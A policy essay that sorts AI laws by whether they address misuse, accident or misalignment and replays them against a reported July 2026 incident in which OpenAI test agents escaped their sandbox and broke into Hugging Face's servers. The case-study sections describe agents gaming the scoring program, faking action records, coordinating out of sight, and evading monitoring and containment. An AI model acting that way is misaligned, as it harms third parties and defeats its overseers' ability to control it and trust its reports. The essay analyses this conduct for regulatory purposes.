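SB 53's clause treats an AI agent's unsupervised cyberattack the same way whether it results from misuse, misalignment or an accident. For example, an agent might break into a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. This is misuse if a criminal gave it the task and walked away, and misalignment if a delivery company told it to increase revenue and it chose extortion. If an agent broke in because it mistook the hospital's network for part of an authorised test, the break-in would be an accident, but it would still be a cyberattack.

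The clause can reasonably be read as a rule about misuse. Criminals already hack, extort and steal, and a criminal with a capable agent no longer needs to supervise each step. As agents improve, most unsupervised attacks may well be ones that someone started on purpose.

The wording fits misalignment better. The clause covers a model that attacks people in pursuit of an unintended goal, unless someone was overseeing it, but not a criminal who directs a model closely. The drafters would also have had less need for the phrase "if the conduct had been committed by a human" if they had only human criminals in mind.

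The clause depends on the lack of supervision and ignores whose goal the attack served, so neither label fits well. The state laws are best described as rules about weapons and unsupervised AI. Lack of supervision is a sensible legal trigger, because a developer can tell that nobody was overseeing an agent long before anyone works out why it acted.

The cause of an incident matters later, when officials choose a remedy. Better checks on access would help against a criminal customer, but a misaligned agent requires containment and changes to training. Under SB 53, California's reporting form must cover the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The form doesn't have to cover who, if anyone, instructed the model to act. California could add that question without changing the definition of a reportable incident.

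The table sorts the main provisions by source.

| Text | Misuse | Accident | Misalignment | Depends on the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU draft of 2021 | Bans on a few practices | High-risk uses | None | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Weapons, cyber offence, manipulation | Only through incident reports | Loss of control | Loss of control that a person causes |
| Executive Order 14110 | Weapons, cyberattacks | Not among its three examples | Evading control by deception | None |
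| SB 1047 | Weapons, help with cyberattacks | Reckless or grossly negligent conduct | Mainly through incident reports | Crimes with limited oversight |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | Weapons | Very little | Evading control, deceiving the developer | Unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes |
| FRONTIER Act | Weapons, including cyber weapons | Very little | Evading control, deceiving the developer | Unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes |
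| AI Kill Switch Act | Possibly, through loose wording | Unintended conduct with large losses | Unintended goals, resisting shutdown, concealment | None |

### From "safety" to "security"

Two government institutes that test AI models changed their names in 2025. In February the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it a similar emphasis on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

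In nuclear regulators' terms, the British change would mean a move from accidents towards misuse. CSIS treats the new names as part of a wider retreat from the word "safety". The international summit series began in Britain as the AI Safety Summit, then became the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in India.

The work changed less than the new names suggest. The British institute started a £15 million fund for alignment research five months after its renaming, and it still studies AI agents that deceive people. In the United States, a House committee has voted to give the renamed centre a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

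### Why weapons and hacking came first

One political explanation is that defence officials have dealt with weapons and hackers for decades, and an administration that distrusts regulation can still support controls on both. CSIS counted 55 uses of the word "security" in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says administration officials had dismissed concerns about national security risks from AI for months, and that their attitude changed after Anthropic announced its Mythos model's hacking abilities in April 2026. The executive order that followed concentrated on cyberattacks.

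Misuse is also easier to test for than loss of control, which helps explain why the order created a test only for cyber abilities. This difference explains the statutes less well, since California and New York included loss of control in theirs without any agreed way to measure it.

Companies have influenced the laws too, but they mostly weakened the duties and left the list of risks alone. The shutdown requirement in SB 1047 was among its most controversial provisions, and CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. Legislators also removed compulsory outside evaluations from SB 53 and RAISE. They added loss of control to both laws while reducing other requirements. If the industry had objected mainly to the risks being covered, it would probably have fought the definition of those risks harder.

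Several of the texts involved the same experts, which probably helps explain why loss of control appears in them. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who has long warned about that risk, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group for the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the code and the report that Newsom commissioned after his veto. Many of the same companies and advocacy groups commented on both the European and American texts.

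Incidents influenced the timing of some bills more than their wording. OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in at Hugging Face two days before Lieu introduced the Kill Switch Act, and POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that he cited the break-in as a reason to act. But the bill's printed text is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, and already contains the definition of loss of control. Mythos may have had more effect on drafting, since the FRONTIER Act's clause on cyber weapons covers an ability that SB 53 omitted a year earlier.

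Shared experts and copied definitions therefore seem to explain which risks appear in the laws, but national security politics and the ease of testing better explain which risks the government acted on first.

### Do these laws crowd out everyday harms?

Some critics object that all of these definitions leave out harms people already experience. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts SB 53's focus on catastrophes with concerns such as misinformation and privacy.

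The damage threshold also excludes some very large harms. If criminals used a model to steal $2,000 from each of a million people, the total loss would be $2 billion, twice the threshold in SB 53. But the law counts only damage from a single incident, and a court would probably treat the thefts as separate incidents. The Great American AI Act, the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, had no such limit, as the Future of Privacy Forum noticed, but the FRONTIER Act restored it.

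A federal law could also displace state laws that deal with everyday harms. The June draft would have suspended state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years, while leaving general laws and rules on the use of AI in place. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project therefore overstates its effect when she says, in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that it gives up state laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection "for nothing in return". But a state law that required a company to change how it trains a chatbot for children might have counted as regulating development. The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk because it limits its ban to three subjects and expressly preserves laws that protect minors.

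Laws about catastrophes have not pushed everyday harms out of state legislation. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes RAISE as unusual because most state AI laws and proposals deal with issues such as bias and discrimination. The concern that catastrophic risks will displace everyday harms is stronger for public bodies with limited staff. When the British institute stopped focusing on bias, that work had to be done by another body or not at all.

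Lowering the thresholds to cover ordinary fraud would be a poor solution, because an office that received thousands of routine reports could miss the one about a model escaping control. Consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws are better suited to everyday harms, as long as Congress lets the states enforce them.

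## Would any of these rules have prevented the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents got out of a test at OpenAI and broke into the computers of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. California officials later decided that the state's reporting law did not cover the break-in. The incident is also a good case for assessing the other instruments, because observers have blamed it on misaligned models, on a badly built test, and on hacking abilities that criminals will soon have.

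### What happened

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first disclosure that it had switched off the filters that normally block such work because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It intended each agent to work alone in an isolated sandbox with no direct connection to the internet.

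The agents could, however, reach a shared service inside OpenAI that supplied them with software. They exploited previously unknown flaws in it and used it to contact one another and the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face with the help of login credentials they had found online. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

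Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous AI system whose owner the company could not identify. OpenAI received an alert about its own network on 19 July, connected the two events the next day and disclosed its part on 21 July. The attack involved two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage.

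OpenAI allowed three outside investigators to examine the incident, two of them from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. They soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes without doing the tasks, but believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. The agents recognised that this was unethical and outside their task, yet at the height of the attack more than 90% of those active on the board took part.

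They were wrong about the scoring. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the program made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

### Misalignment, accident or misuse

The agents' behaviour fits misalignment closely. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill, and the agents pursued a passing score any way they could. OpenAI traced this habit to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where OpenAI kept the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

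Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, mention the possibility that the agents were using every available means to do what OpenAI had asked, which would make them overzealous rather than misaligned. But the investigators later found agents that deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which is hard to explain as zeal for the task.

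Other people blame whoever built the test. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) quotes the security expert Dan Guido, who called the event "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) also blames a lack of oversight and safeguards.

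OpenAI's August reports support this view, because they describe several missed warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but those on duty advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI blocked the routes it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet.

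The design of the test made things worse. It included 198 tasks, 22% of the total of 898, that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also ran the test without the software it uses elsewhere to monitor models' written reasoning. It estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

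No person wanted this harm, so the break-in was not misuse, although Hugging Face at first assumed that it faced a hostile attacker. The next attack could be misuse, because OpenAI warns in its technical report that attackers will copy the method. For *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute to imagine a foreign state doing the same things on purpose. He replied that people would probably call it cyber-espionage and that indictments or sanctions would follow.

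Existing controls on misuse also hindered the victim. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters, which could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, blocked its requests. The company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. Kahn and Forlini (2026) interviewed Robert Trager of Oxford University for *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*. He expects governments to restrict open-weight models, and thinks governments would then have to help defend the companies that relied on them.

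If the label depends on whose aim the harmful act served, the break-in counts as misalignment, and OpenAI's carelessness is a separate finding. Both contributed, since models without the habit of cheating would probably have stayed inside a weak sandbox, and a much stronger sandbox might have held these models. Each side's choice of label also suits its interests. Boone quotes OpenAI's spokesman on "misaligned model activity", while California blames the company's decisions in its lawsuit.

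Experiments could show how much each cause contributed. When OpenAI gave models the instructions and software that its customers' versions use, their tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold, so the set-up mattered a great deal. But a hundredth of 700 agents is still seven, and a single agent found the credentials and shared them with the rest. A more informative experiment would put the research model in a secure sandbox, with tasks it could solve or abandon without penalty. If it still looked for a way out, the fault would lie mostly in its training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs caused such behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further.

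Outsiders have checked only part of the evidence. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how well its safeguards worked and limited the investigation almost entirely to the events of 7–13 July. The investigators could examine what the agents did and why, but the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. The company has little reason to invent such failures, though it may have left some out.

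### Replaying the instruments

The table imagines that each instrument had been in force by May 2026. The verdicts are judgements.

| Instrument | Would it have applied? | Would it have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption tax | No, because no customer was using the agents | No |
| Sector limit | No, because OpenAI was testing the agents, not using them in a restricted sector | No |
| Release licence | Only to GPT-5.6 Sol | No |
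| Licence for training or internal deployment | Yes | Possibly, if OpenAI had needed approval to restart the test |
| Liability | Yes | No, it only answers the harm |
| Containment standard | Yes, if it covered internal tests | Probably |
| Reporting duty | Not as California wrote it; a broader duty would have | Possibly, if it covered the warning in May |
| Halt power | Yes | Not by itself, because OpenAI could already stop the test |

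A tax on computing, unlike an adoption tax, would have applied to the test. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board, so a tax high enough to shrink those budgets might have reduced the danger slightly. But probably no rate would have made a company this rich run a shorter safety test.

The United States had something close to a release licence at the time, but it did not prevent the break-in. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol widely on 9 July, after talks with officials about its safeguards. The break-in began two days later, during a test in which OpenAI had left those safeguards off. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, attributes only about 5% of the agents' activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model that was also involved would not have needed a release licence.

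A release licence might even lead to more tests of this kind. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, calls for compulsory evaluations before deployment. But ExploitGym was itself a pre-deployment evaluation, so this proposal would need strict rules on how to run the tests. Branch's other proposals, including incident reports and a government power to intervene, are better suited to this incident.

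A licence for training or internal deployment would have covered both models, but officials would probably have approved the plan in May, because OpenAI had tested its sandbox and nobody knew about the flaws in the shared service. The better opportunity to prevent the break-in came between 5 July, when OpenAI took the damaged service offline, and 7 July, when testing resumed. The leaders of the response did not yet understand that agents had been cooperating. If the licence had barred OpenAI from resuming testing until it explained how the agents got in, someone would have had to connect the July crash with the message board that colleagues had seen in May.

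American companies can already be liable for damages when they are careless, but that did not stop the test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI's team, and Hugging Face joined OpenAI's trusted-access programme. Under Shavell's theory, liability gives companies little incentive to take care when victims are unlikely to sue. A victim may prefer to stay on good terms with a powerful supplier. In that case, enforcement falls to public officials such as the attorneys general of California and Alabama.

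A containment standard had the best chance of preventing the break-in, but its wording would have mattered a lot. The sandbox already had no direct internet access, so a rule against that would have changed nothing. For high-risk work, OpenAI now also forbids indirect routes to the internet, such as a shared service that can reach it. That rule would have closed the path the agents used. They might have found another, as an agent did in September, so the standard would also have needed to require test attacks by capable models.

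The usefulness of a reporting duty would have depended mostly on timing. Suppose a law had required a report within 15 days of any unauthorised internet access by a frontier model. If OpenAI's staff noticed the access on 26 May, the report would have been due on 10 June, a month before the break-in. If the 15 days had started only with the alert of 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the break-in began. Even the earlier report would have helped only if the officials who received it had the skill to understand it and the power to act on it.

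Being able to halt a system helps little if nobody decides to halt it. Under a rule that OpenAI has since adopted, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June they could not have established that, because they had already linked the alert to agents misusing the shared service. But a pause would have prevented the break-in only if OpenAI had then found out what the agents were doing. A government order to halt would have come too late, because officials first heard of the attack after it was over.

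### Why the reporting laws did not apply

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in identical words. Arnold and Llerena point out that three of the four kinds require actual harm, but the break-in injured nobody and caused limited financial loss. Only the fourth kind, deception of the developer, could apply, and it requires three conditions to all hold.

One legal condition is that the agents used deception against the developer. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought it was arguable whether they had, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden anything. The investigators later found small faked records of agents' actions in more than 7% of the transcripts they examined. But the agents were trying to fool the scoring program, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A court would have to decide whether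 fooling a developer's software counts as deceiving the developer.

The deception must also occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower interpretation fits the law's wording better, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, not deception or an attack on a real company.

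Finally, the incident must demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk". This is the hardest condition to meet, because the damage at Hugging Face was so far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The argument that the incident meets it has grown stronger since August, when OpenAI called the event a warning shot and said that today's models make loss of control possible. But a developer could argue that almost every improvement in a model's abilities increases the risk a little.

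California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, did not think the law applied. Mission Local reports that one of the office's deputy directors told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". That was more than two weeks before OpenAI and the investigators published their detailed findings. Arnold and Llerena object to this sequence, in which a developer has to know whether agents deceived anyone, and how dangerous that was, before it knows whether it must report. The purpose of a report is to help officials find those things out.

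California's separate duty to send summaries about internal use fills little of the gap because it covers only an "assessment of catastrophic risk", as quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. If OpenAI did not assess the May message board as a catastrophic risk, this duty did not require it to send a summary about the board.

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or show that safety or security measures have failed. The last criterion alone would cover the agents' activity in May. Arnold and Llerena would keep the reports short and let officials ask for more information, which makes a low reporting threshold practical.

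OpenAI proposed a narrower change in August. It wants the law to cover models in training and evaluation, and conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This would clearly have covered the break-in. But in June the agents took over a service inside OpenAI, so the company could have argued that no third party was at risk. The most useful warnings may come when only the developer has been harmed, so a good reporting law should cover those incidents too.

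### Does fear of powerful AI lead to the wrong rules?

Klonick thinks the policy debate started badly because people accepted OpenAI's description of models so capable that they forced their way out. That description also advertises the models. Klonick argues that treating the event as an existential threat "systematically selects for the wrong regulatory responses", such as a kill switch, which suits a machine that is too powerful. In Klonick's view, the break-in exposed a company that had disabled its own safeguards and misconfigured the models' enclosure, and that faced no outside oversight, duty to disclose or clear liability.

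Klonick would instead require incident reports, independent audits of containment and testing, liability for harm to third parties, and security standards for internal tests. The choice matters because bad rules are hard to replace. Klonick's example is the cookie notice, which remains on websites even though it does little good.

Klonick is right about the switch, because OpenAI was able to stop its test in June, and a law requiring that ability would not have changed the advice its staff gave. The missed warnings, which OpenAI disclosed after Klonick wrote in July, make the charge of carelessness more convincing.

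The claim about selection is less convincing. The AI Kill Switch Act, Klonick's main example of a misguided response, would also require companies to report safety incidents, a measure on Klonick's own list. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, calls the event "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. METR, where Cotra works, has responded by asking for independent investigations. Some people who fear superintelligence want measures that Klonick would reject, such as the international ban proposed by Andrea Miotti of the non-profit ControlAI, but they can also support Klonick's rules.

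Klonick concludes that the models escaped because "someone left the door open". The best reply is that on 5 and 6 July OpenAI closed the openings it had found, and within days the agents had made new ones, using flaws that the software's own maker did not know about. An ordinary firm's security repairs don't have to withstand hundreds of agents whose training has rewarded them for getting around obstacles.

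Klonick's rules would therefore have to set higher security standards than most companies meet, and also cover training. OpenAI is now changing its training to reward models that recognise a broken task and stop. An auditor who inspected only the sandbox would have no reason to ask for that change. Klonick's list is still the right place to start, but lawmakers should add a duty to let auditors examine what the developer's training rewards.
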